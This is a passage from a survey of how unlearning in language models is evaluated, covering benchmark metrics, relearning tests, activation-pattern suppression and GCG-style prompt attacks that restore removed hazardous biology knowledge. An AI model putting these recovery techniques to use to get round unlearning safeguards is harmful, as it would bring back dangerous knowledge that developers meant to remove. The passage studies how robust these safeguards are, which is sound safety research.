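$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

and searches for the best $\lambda$ in the manner of a binary search, measuring extraction strength for each mixture. Finally, it mixes the result with the second unlearned model in the same way. Yang and colleagues report that this cut the cost of finding a good model by about 70% on TOFU and about 60% on WMDP and MUSE, compared with repeated tuning.

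The procedure also makes gradient difference a strong baseline. After averaging, gradient difference had a higher statistical score than tuned NPO and tuned SimNPO on all six models. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached 7.19 in 1.5 GPU-hours, while SimNPO reached 7.12 in 6.6. When SimNPO was also averaged, gradient difference still scored higher on four of the six models and was almost level on a fifth. But the judge favored SimNPO, giving it 4.4 on Llama-3.1-8B and gradient difference 2.1 when both were averaged. Gradient difference matches SimNPO at balancing forgetting with retention and uses less compute, but models trained with SimNPO give better answers to questions about the forgotten subject.

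## Checking that the benchmark score measures forgetting

The comparison of gradient difference with SimNPO shows that the choice of score can determine which method a paper recommends, so it makes sense to test the score before trusting the ranking. An easy test is to change the benchmark questions in ways that shouldn't affect the result and see whether it holds.

### Harmless changes to the questions

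In *Position*, Thaker and colleagues made changes of this kind to several benchmarks. For TOFU, they combined a question about a forget-set author and one about a retain-set author into a single prompt. In their example, the model should have forgotten Nikolai Abilov and remembered Adwoa Ampomah, both invented authors. The retrained reference gave a vague, wrong answer about Abilov and named Ampomah correctly. A model unlearned with preference optimization refused the whole prompt. ECO uses a classifier to spot forget-set questions and corrupts the model's input when it finds one, but the classifier missed Abilov and the model answered both questions correctly.

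Thaker and colleagues then ran many such pairs with 10% of the authors marked for forgetting, and scored the retain half of each reply by its word overlap with the right answer. Preference optimization and ECO had scored well on retain questions alone but did much worse on the pairs, mostly because they treated the whole prompt as a forget question. Gradient ascent scored lower on retain questions alone, but its score hardly changed on the pairs. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, because a reply that did not separate the two answers was scored in full as the retain answer. The refusals are still failures, because they don't answer the question about Ampomah.

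One test for WMDP altered the MMLU questions that check general ability, replacing one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget texts. The right answer stayed in place. With RMU, accuracy on college biology fell by 20%, compared with 2% for the original Zephyr-7B. Across all of MMLU it fell by 27%, compared with 12% for the original. Since the original model also lost accuracy, over two fifths of RMU's drop on MMLU could be ordinary sensitivity to reworded options, and only the rest counts against unlearning.

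RMU probably causes the extra drop by disrupting the model's activations wherever hazardous terms appear, even in an option that nobody would choose. The claim that RMU preserves general ability therefore holds only when the questions don't mention the forgotten subject. A later version of RMU adds latent adversarial training, which teaches the model to withstand disturbances to its activations. This version did worse than guessing in every subject tested.

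Another problem with ECO's WMDP result is that its developers trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget texts supplied for that purpose. The standard testing software puts a line naming the topic before each question. The word "college" often appears in the MMLU topics but not in the WMDP topics, and the classifier had learned to rely on it. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

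Thaker and colleagues also trained a classifier on some WMDP questions and tested it on others. Filtering with it lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, about as far as RMU did, but left accuracy on ordinary virology at 49.4%, close to the original model's score. The same kind of classifier performed at chance when trained on the supplied forget texts. Filtering can work on WMDP, but these results depended on training the classifier on similar questions. They therefore recommend that benchmark designers hold back some questions, including some in a format that developers have not seen.

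### Testing the metrics on models with known training

Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics on models for which they knew whether the training data had included certain facts. They trained 30 versions of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the facts about 10% of TOFU's authors, presented as the original questions and answers, as paraphrased answers or as biographies. They trained another 30 without these facts, some only on the other authors and the rest also on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities.

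A metric's faithfulness is its AUC on these two groups, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. Plain word overlap had an AUC of only 0.79, because a model can match the stock phrasing of an answer without knowing the fact in it.

They also checked whether a good score survives changes to the model, using about 400 unlearned models from eight methods. For each metric, they kept only the models that the metric judged to have forgotten and that had lost no more than 20% of their usefulness. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the unlearned model and the retrained reference on the forget set for one pass. With $m$ for a metric that rises with knowledge,

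$$R=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{retrain}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{retrain}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unlearn}}^{\text{after}}-m_{\text{unlearn}}^{\text{before}}},\;1\right)$$

If the reference gains 0.3 and the unlearned model gains 0.6, then $R=0.5$. The unlearned model learned the facts twice as fast as a model that never saw them, so the metric probably missed some remaining knowledge.

The other change was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits (here four) to save memory. It teaches the model nothing, so it shouldn't raise the score:

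$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{unlearn}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unlearn}}^{\text{after}}},\;1\right)$$

The paper's text swaps the "before" and "after" labels. This would raise a metric's score when knowledge returns, but the paper's description of the test matches the version above. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of $R$ and $Q$. The table shows seven of the twelve metrics.

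| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization, $Q$ | Relearning, $R$ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
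| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Exact memorization is the share of tokens in the right answer that the model ranks first when given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. Extraction strength, which Yüce and colleagues used for tuning, also gives the model the beginning of the answer. This may explain why both metrics are faithful, since a model that would not start the answer unprompted can still continue it correctly. Both also depend on which token ranks first, which quantization changes less than the exact probabilities. The rest of the table fits this explanation. Word overlap and the truth ratio, which compares two answers, were also robust to quantization, while raw probabilities and membership inference were not.

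The truth ratio was the most faithful metric but did poorly on relearning, so a paper that reports only TOFU's own scores may overstate how much the model has forgotten. Even extraction strength scored only 0.68 on relearning. The faithfulness test used 60 models that were all trained normally, without any unlearning. It therefore shows whether a metric can distinguish models that have the knowledge from models that don't, but not whether it can detect knowledge that unlearning has hidden. Only the robustness tests check for hidden knowledge, and all of the evidence comes from one small model and one benchmark.

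### How the ranking changes with the score

Dorna and colleagues compared the eight methods, measuring forgetting with the four metrics that had the best overall scores. When the ranking included forgetting, privacy and usefulness, SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52. Without privacy, gradient difference rises from last place to first, while RMU drops to fifth and SimNPO to sixth.

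If the aim is to match the retrained reference, the ranking that includes privacy is the better one. With privacy included, the reference scores 0.58, more than any of the eight methods. Without privacy, its score would be 0.47, the harmonic mean of 0.31 for forgetting and 0.99 for usefulness, which would put it below six of the eight methods. (The paper's table without privacy still lists 0.58, apparently carried over from the other table.) The reference represents perfect unlearning, so a score that ranks it this low cannot measure closeness to perfect unlearning. The score without privacy could still be useful to a developer who wants the facts to be as hard to get as possible.

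The ranking that includes privacy also has a weakness, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and usefulness alone. They left privacy out because measuring it requires the retrained reference model. This favours settings that forget too much, which the final ranking then penalises. NPO scored only 0.06 for privacy, but other settings from the same search might have done better.

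### Multiple-choice answers and free answers

A model can also fail a multiple-choice question for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025) compared 12 methods for removing WMDP's biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using both multiple-choice questions and questions that call for a written answer.

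On one question about virus genomes, the original model chose the right option, B, while the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose D. Judged by multiple choice, the two methods worked equally well. When the unlearned models had to write an answer, neither gave a normal wrong answer. The NPO model repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

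Fan and colleagues scored written answers with an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. The entailment score is the share of questions where the tested model's reply implies the right answer, so a lower score means less of the knowledge appeared in the replies. They repeated the scoring with a larger entailment model and with GPT-4o-mini to see whether the choice of judge affected the results.

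| Model | Entailment model | Larger entailment model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three judges, two entailment models and GPT-4o-mini, put the 12 methods in the same order apart from ties, so the ranking does not depend on the judge. The two entailment models' scores never differed by more than 0.02, and GPT-4o-mini was usually stricter, by up to 0.10. This agreement doesn't show that a low score means forgetting. ELM trains the model to answer as a novice in the subject would. TAR scored zero with every judge, but Qi and colleagues had found that it left the same model almost unable to solve written arithmetic problems.

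The benchmark score should be paired with a test of free answers on unrelated subjects. Fan and colleagues used GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about how to format its answer. Methods that lower the probability of the forget text, such as gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, lost the ability to do these tasks while keeping much of their multiple-choice score. TAR also did much worse than RMU on free answers. DPO, which teaches the model to decline, stayed close to the original model.

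In a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, NPO and RMU had similar scores on MMLU (0.72 and 0.76) and WMDP (0.36 and 0.32), but very different scores on GSM8K (0.00 and 0.90) and IFEval (0.14 and 0.45). This contrast is clearer than in the Llama model, where NPO had already lost more on MMLU, scoring 0.46 against RMU's 0.60.

The Llama models' next-token scores suggest why. NPO had pushed the scores for A, B, C and D down to similar low values, while meaningless tokens scored much higher. A multiple-choice test compares only the scores of the four letters, so it cannot detect that they fell below those of meaningless tokens. RMU kept the scores closer to the original model's but changed how the four options ranked.

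Quantization results can mislead in the same way if nobody checks retained knowledge. On MUSE's books, four-bit quantization lowered RMU's score for forgotten knowledge from 24.4 to 8.2, but it also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 59.6 to 25.8. The model had become worse, so the first drop isn't evidence of better forgetting. With NPO, the same quantization raised the score for forgotten knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3.

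Fan and colleagues rank RMU as the best overall balance of forgetting and usefulness. Two of them helped develop SimNPO, so a preference for their own method doesn't explain the ranking. But the ranking averages each method's places rather than its scores. It also gives forgetting in written answers a quarter of the weight even when the answers are garbled, so methods that destroy the model's writing still get credit for forgetting.

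### Where the changes fall inside the model

Two models with the same accuracy may have changed in different ways internally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) proposes a method, TRIAGE, to complement ordinary tests. It compares the model's weights before and after unlearning, using the forget set, neighbouring material that the model should keep (such as harmless biology), and general text from Wikipedia.

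For each weight $\theta_i$ and body of text $C$, TRIAGE averages the squared gradient of the loss. This is the importance measure that SSD was supposed to use. It shows how strongly the loss on that text responds to the weight. The main measure, CoFi, is the percentage change in the whole list of these values:

$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,\qquad \Delta(C)=100\cdot\frac{\|F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|}$$

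where $\theta'$ are the weights after unlearning. A second measure, CHess, does the same for the curvature of the loss, but it doesn't affect the classification. Ataee and Triantafillou sort each model by applying these rules in order:

1. If all three changes are below 1.5%, the update is a no-op.
2. If the change on general text exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two, the update is globally destructive.
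3. If the forget set changed more than the neighbouring text, the update is partially localized.
4. Otherwise it is collateral dominant.

They chose the 0.75 threshold after seeing the data. None of the ratios for 65 combinations of method and model fell between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that range gives the same classes.

Selected results for WMDP on Llama-3.1-8B follow. The last two columns give the loss of accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

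| Method | Class | CoFi, forget | CoFi, neighbouring | CoFi, general | Accuracy lost, forget | Accuracy lost, neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06 | 12.24 | 1.85 | 29.4 | 16.4 |
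| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 2.81 | 4.69 | 11.40 | 55.1 | 59.0 |

The two extreme classes agree with the accuracy results. ATU changed almost nothing, while gradient difference lowered WMDP accuracy to chance by damaging the whole model. The comparison with general text also helps interpret fine-tuning tests, because a ruined model recovers little and can look resistant.

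The classes in the middle are less certain. The 95% intervals for RMU's two changes, $7.05\pm0.32$ and $6.04\pm1.19$, overlap, and so do those for Adaptive-RMU, so the distinction between these two methods is weak. On the biology texts alone, though, RMU's difference had the same sign at three sample sizes. DPO's difference is clear but hard to interpret, because DPO changed the neighbouring text more than twice as much as the forget set, yet the model lost only 6.6% of its accuracy on neighbouring questions.

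Across the 12 methods, the gap in CoFi between forget and neighbouring text was almost uncorrelated with the same gap in accuracy ($r=-0.13$). Ataee and Triantafillou take this as evidence that TRIAGE adds information, and suggest that TRIAGE may detect damage that the questions miss. But the correlation would also be near zero if the gap in CoFi measured nothing of practical importance. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that CoFi doesn't measure whether knowledge is gone, and that they have no right answer to test against because nobody knows where knowledge is actually located in the weights.

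The classes also describe particular trained models more than methods. RMU was partially localized on the Llama models, collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B. Tuning may also matter, since the paper lists only one configuration per method, and ATU might have had an effect at a higher learning rate. On TOFU, most changes were close to zero, which could mean that removing a few recently learned facts requires little change to the model or that the method failed. TRIAGE is most useful for identifying models that need more testing.

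### Four models to score first

Before ranking any methods, a researcher can run the proposed score on four models for which the right result is known in advance.

1. The original model has forgotten nothing, so its result sets the bottom of the scale. That may be well above zero, as with the statistical score that Yang and colleagues used.
2. The retrained reference should come out on top if the claim is about matching it. On a benchmark without a reference, the researcher can make one by using invented facts, as TOFU does. This is only a partial substitute, because methods can behave differently on facts learned in pretraining.
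3. A prompted model is the original with an instruction to act as if it didn't know the subject. Its weights are unchanged, so a score that is supposed to measure removal from the weights should give it the same result as the original. WMDP accuracy does not.
4. A deliberately damaged model is easy to make by adding random noise to the weights or running gradient ascent for too long. It will probably pass the forgetting test, so the usefulness test has to fail it. MMLU alone may not, which is why at least one usefulness test should require written answers.

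Each of the four needs several random seeds, as when comparing methods. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with reworded questions and with prompts that mix forget and retain topics. If the score can't separate the damaged model from the retrained reference, a method may lead on that score only because it did more damage.

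## Testing whether removed knowledge comes back

A good benchmark score measures only the model as the developer left it. A relearning test fine-tunes the model a little and checks how much of the removed knowledge comes back. If the facts return faster than a model could learn them from scratch, unlearning probably only hid them.

### Why the training facts must differ from the test facts

This reasoning fails if the tester trains the model on the same facts that the questions ask about, because even a model that never had those facts can learn them in training. *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, still uses this design. On TOFU, it fine-tunes each unlearned model on the forget set for one pass and reports how far an overall score falls. BLADE and a competing method, PDU, both do badly on this test. Some of the fall may come from recovered knowledge and some from new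 learning, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, train a model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. They chose this over counting the training steps the model needs to relearn the facts, because there is no reliable baseline for how many steps would count as fast.

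They first define what removal would mean. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had removed the answer, the final weights would have been the same, apart from randomness in training, had the true date been the other one. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights after it. Removal then means

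$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them still couldn't guess the last. After unlearning the whole set, they split it into $T$ and $V$, fine-tune the model on $T$, and measure its accuracy on $V$. Because unlearning suppressed both parts in the same way, training on $T$ may also undo the suppression of $V$. But $T$ does not contain the answers to $V$, so the training should not teach them.

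### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger ran this test on Llama-3-8B with four collections of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions. They cut the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785 to remove questions that shared information. The fourth was the birth years of invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning. For each collection, they used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing, and repeated the test with a second split.

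They tested gradient difference, RMU, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, all at strengths that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. For the facts from pretraining, training on $T$ brought accuracy on $V$ back close to its original level. This happened even when they made RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, so cautious settings don't explain the result.

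Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate of at least 88% for these facts. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after the extra training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. Random guessing produces a rate above zero: if the original model scores 80%, a model that guesses among four options has a recovery rate of $25/80$, or 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is 83% of the way from the guessing score of 25% to the original model's 80%.

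The results differed for the invented birth years, where RMU again had a high recovery rate but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Since the original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the models unlearned with these two methods must also have had accuracy below 35% on $V$. Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a model that had never seen any of the birth years, and it reached at most 31.2%. So the two methods left little of this knowledge that the test could find.

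Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make the changes easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach the model invented facts, as TOFU does, may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. However, they tested only one such collection, and errors in it had affected their earlier results. In an earlier version of the paper, the test did recover the birth years. A reviewer's question about duplicate names then revealed that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

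Deeb and Roger also checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught the model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and training on $T$ raised it to 83%. This shows that the test can find hidden knowledge, but a low result doesn't prove removal. They acknowledge that the test might miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the model. It also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

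### Recovered share and the RMU re-examination

The recovered share is the part of the lost accuracy that a test brings back:

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{\text{accuracy after the test}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

The recovered fraction is zero if nothing comes back and one if everything does. For the birth years that Deeb and Roger hid on purpose, it is $(83-35)/(98-35)$, or 76%.

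The measure also works for tests that involve no training. In 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai compared the activations of the original Zephyr-7B with those of the version unlearned with RMU. They found that suppressing one pattern in the unlearned model's activations brought back much of its knowledge. Another researcher later repeated the test on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearned with RMU. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, and the original model scored 73.2%. The recovered share is

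$$\frac{53.9-28.0}{73.2-28.0}=\frac{25.9}{45.2}\approx 57\%$$

This confirms the original finding on a second model. Suppressing random patterns or a comparison pattern built the same way had no significant effect, and general ability, as measured by MMLU, stayed about the same.

The replication also covered five other methods and a second test, which involved fine-tuning each model on school mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions in percent, with the recovered share in brackets. ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains the model to say that it doesn't know.

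| Method | Pattern suppressed | Trained on mathematics | MMLU, before and after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 → 53.9 (57%) | 28.1 → 69.5 (92%) | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3 → 57.9 (61%) | 34.0 → 57.8 (61%) | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.6 → 56.4 (64%) | 26.8 → 49.3 (48%) | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | none confirmed | 27.2 → 44.3 (37%) | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 → 42.1 (19%) | 35.2 → 40.4 (14%) | 47.3 → 41.1 |
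| Gradient difference | none confirmed | 26.4 → 54.1 (59%) | 24.9 → 54.7 |

The mathematics result for RMU is especially strong evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model can't learn virology from arithmetic problems. For gradient difference, MMLU accuracy rose by 30 points along with the biology score. Unlearning had broken the model's general performance and the extra training partly repaired it, so the 59% doesn't show that biology knowledge specifically had been hidden.

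The 64% for NPO is hard to interpret because the NPO model wrote incoherent text in response to every question. It got better at ranking the four answer letters, but it couldn't explain or use the knowledge. Even for RMU, the score overstates how much knowledge came back. On questions where suppressing the pattern had changed the answer, the model's written reasoning supported the right option only 40% of the time. On questions it had answered correctly throughout, its reasoning did so 63% of the time, so some of the incoherence predated the test.

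The researcher also checked whether the models were simply refusing to answer. Only RMU with ILU had a refusal mechanism that could be cleanly switched off. Switching it off cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but brought back no biology knowledge, so at least in that model, unlearning worked by some means other than refusal.

One of RMU's developers replied to Arditi and Chughtai that the original paper had mostly addressed a narrower threat, in which an attacker fine-tunes a model through a company's servers and the company applies unlearning afterwards. The attacker therefore cannot change the unlearned model. The developer welcomed the tests against other attackers, and wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a way of interrupting harmful output.

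This is a fair reply, and the re-examination doesn't refute the narrower claim. But a model unlearned with RMU still has much of the knowledge it was meant to lose, which undermines Li and colleagues' broader argument that unlearning is safer than training a model to refuse.

### How closely the training text must be related

An attacker may not have any of the forgotten facts to train on. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested "benign relearning", which trains the model on text that is related to the forgotten material but doesn't contain the answers.

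Hu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark. They then trained it on questions that mentioned only one book by each author and asked it to name each author's other books. It succeeded for 40% of the authors after 30 training steps, but for only 20% after 60, because longer training made it repeat the wording it had just seen. A Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors scored 0% after the same training. That model hadn't learned the rest of TOFU either, so the control is imperfect, but familiarity with the benchmark would hardly help a model guess the exact title of an invented book.

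Their experiment with copyrighted text is even harder to explain as new learning, because knowing general facts about a novel's characters isn't enough to reproduce its text word for word. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, unlearned it, and then trained the model on general facts about the three main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing none of the excerpt. Unlearning with gradient ascent had reduced the overlap between the model's output and the true continuation of 15 passages from 0.84 to 0.19. Training on the facts raised it to 0.78, recovering 91% of the drop.

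Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each word of the forget text less likely but leaves the associations between words in place. To test this, they had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony" one or more times. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had originally appeared seven times, "Mark" came back in every case after 17 training steps. With three appearances it came back in 23% of cases, and with one appearance it never did. Strongly associated facts therefore seem easiest to bring back, though lists of names are much simpler than real text.

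On WMDP, too, recovery depended on the relevance of the training text. After unlearning with gradient ascent, multiple-choice accuracy was 24.7%. Training on general knowledge related to the questions raised it to 47.8%, or 43.8% if the text was in German, but training on gibberish raised it only to 25.1%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few samples related to the forgotten subject fully restored knowledge removed by methods related to RMU, while unrelated samples did not.

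Other experiments have recovered removed knowledge by training on unrelated text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) took models unlearned with RMU and the gradient-ascent method LLMU and fine-tuned them on ordinary web pages. The results for the WMDP biology questions, in percent, were as follows.

| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After training on web text |
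|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |

The recovered shares are all between 99% and 103%. The models' starting scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because they often failed to answer at all. When the Llama model unlearned with LLMU did answer, it was right 59% of the time. If extra training had only made that model answer every question at random, its score would have risen from 3% to 25%, a recovered share of 32% without any knowledge. Its actual score after the extra training was 72.7%, far too high to be explained by random answers.

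These findings don't necessarily conflict. Doshi and Stickland trained for 1,000 steps, although 100 were usually enough in a similar experiment on general biology. *Beyond Forgetting* used only a small number of samples. Ordinary web pages and mathematics problems are also coherent text, unlike gibberish, so training on them may restore normal activations that RMU disturbed. One failed attempt to recover knowledge by training on unrelated text is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

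Measured recovery also depends on the form of the answer. When Hu and colleagues tried benign relearning on RMU, the recovered share was 83% for multiple-choice questions but only 9% for written answers, because most of the replies repeated one token. A version of the attack that used information about where RMU had changed the model raised the share for written answers to 73%, so the model still had knowledge that the ordinary test had failed to bring out in writing.

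### When little comes back

A low recovered share can mean that the knowledge is gone, that the test was too weak, or that the model no longer works. Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning test on 11 models unlearned on WMDP. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy and Adaptive-RMU 30, while the models that unlearning had ruined regained little.

Methods are also harder to compare when their accuracies differ before relearning, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out. Suppose the original model scores 70%. One method lowers this to 30%, and a relearning test raises it to 50%. Another lowers it to 45%, and the test raises it to 55%. The second method has the smaller gain and the smaller recovered share (40% against 50%), but it leaves the attacker with a more accurate model. The paper avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints that have nearly the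 same accuracy after unlearning. A simpler precaution is to publish the original, unlearned and relearned accuracies along with the share.

Some papers on newer methods report little recovery. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), for example, training on two of five forgotten topics brought back at most 9 of 60 answers about the other three.

### Tests that may teach the answers

Most of the evidence so far suggests that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the tests behind this conclusion are unsound. Three of the eight authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, and three helped create the TOFU benchmark, so they are partly criticising their own work.

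Their first objection is that a relearning test can teach the model the knowledge it is meant to recover, even if the training and test questions concern different people. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU, ten for each, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have known anything about these authors beforehand, but its accuracy on held-out questions still improved significantly. In a relearning test on an unlearned model, the same improvement would have looked like removed knowledge coming back.

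Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that let a model guess facts about one author from facts about others. Phi-1.5 might also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Training it on questions about another subject would help separate these explanations. Under either explanation, the gain is not recovered knowledge, so a relearning test on these questions needs a control.

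They make a similar argument about prompts. In an earlier study, Enhanced GCG, a variant of the GCG attack, had found a string of 100 tokens that brought an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\ \text{bits}$$

Each four-choice answer takes two bits, so storing 55% of the answers to 1,300 questions would take $1{,}300\times2\times0.55=1{,}430$ bits. The string could in principle contain those answers.

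But the search in that study used fewer than ten questions. A string can't contain answers the search had no access to, except through patterns shared between questions or knowledge in the model itself. The calculation shows only that the string had room for the answers.

Feng and colleagues therefore tried to show that a prompt can carry knowledge. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that model and seven of the questions to search for a string. Putting the string before each question raised the accuracy of the original model, before this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string brought in new knowledge. The string could have done so, because the search used a model that had memorised all the answers. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the original model already contained more biology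 knowledge than its 39.9% suggested, and that the string helped it answer in the right form.

Their other objection is that the result depends on the task, so a test can understate or overstate what remains. With Enhanced GCG, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked the model's written answers. In another comparison, the right answer was harder to draw out in writing after RMU than in the original model, but easier after NPO. Models also relearned from fewer examples when the training data matched the format used for unlearning.

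Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and report how much information a test could add, and that they measure several forms of answer. They also suggest searching for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given text. If the prompt is much shorter than the text, the model must have supplied part of it. Finding such a prompt is good evidence that the information is still there, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is gone, because a model can know a fact without having memorised a particular sentence that states it.

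These objections are most serious for relearning tests that use TOFU or multiple-choice questions and have no control. They are less serious for the verbatim Harry Potter passages or the training on mathematics. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a result by Jakub Łucki and colleagues in which training on just five samples from the retain set raised the RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The model can hardly have learned the answers to hundreds of questions from five samples.

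Deeb and Roger had a control for the invented birth years but not for facts from pretraining, because they had no model that lacked those facts. Accuracy on the birth years also recovered after RMU, so the evidence that RMU hides knowledge is good. After gradient difference, accuracy recovered only on the pretrained facts. Pretrained knowledge may be harder to remove, as they suggest, or those questions may have shared more information than they thought. The first explanation seems more likely, because shared patterns would have to be very strong to bring accuracy almost back to its original level.

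Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few unlearning methods on academic benchmarks. Their experiments show that some common tests can mislead, but not that unlearning works better than its critics say.

### A model that never had the knowledge

These tests need a control model that never had the knowledge and goes through the same test. If the control improves as much as the unlearned model, both learned the facts from the test. If the unlearned model improves much more, the difference is evidence that some of the knowledge remained. The retrained reference is the best control because it has learned everything else that the unlearned model has. Retraining is infeasible for modern language models, as Shankar and colleagues note, so researchers use substitutes such as invented facts.

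Small image classifiers make the full comparison possible. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then unlearned 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures. They chose atypical pictures, which a model tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. The retrained reference classified slightly under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, brought accuracy on these pictures down close to that level, so they appeared to have worked.

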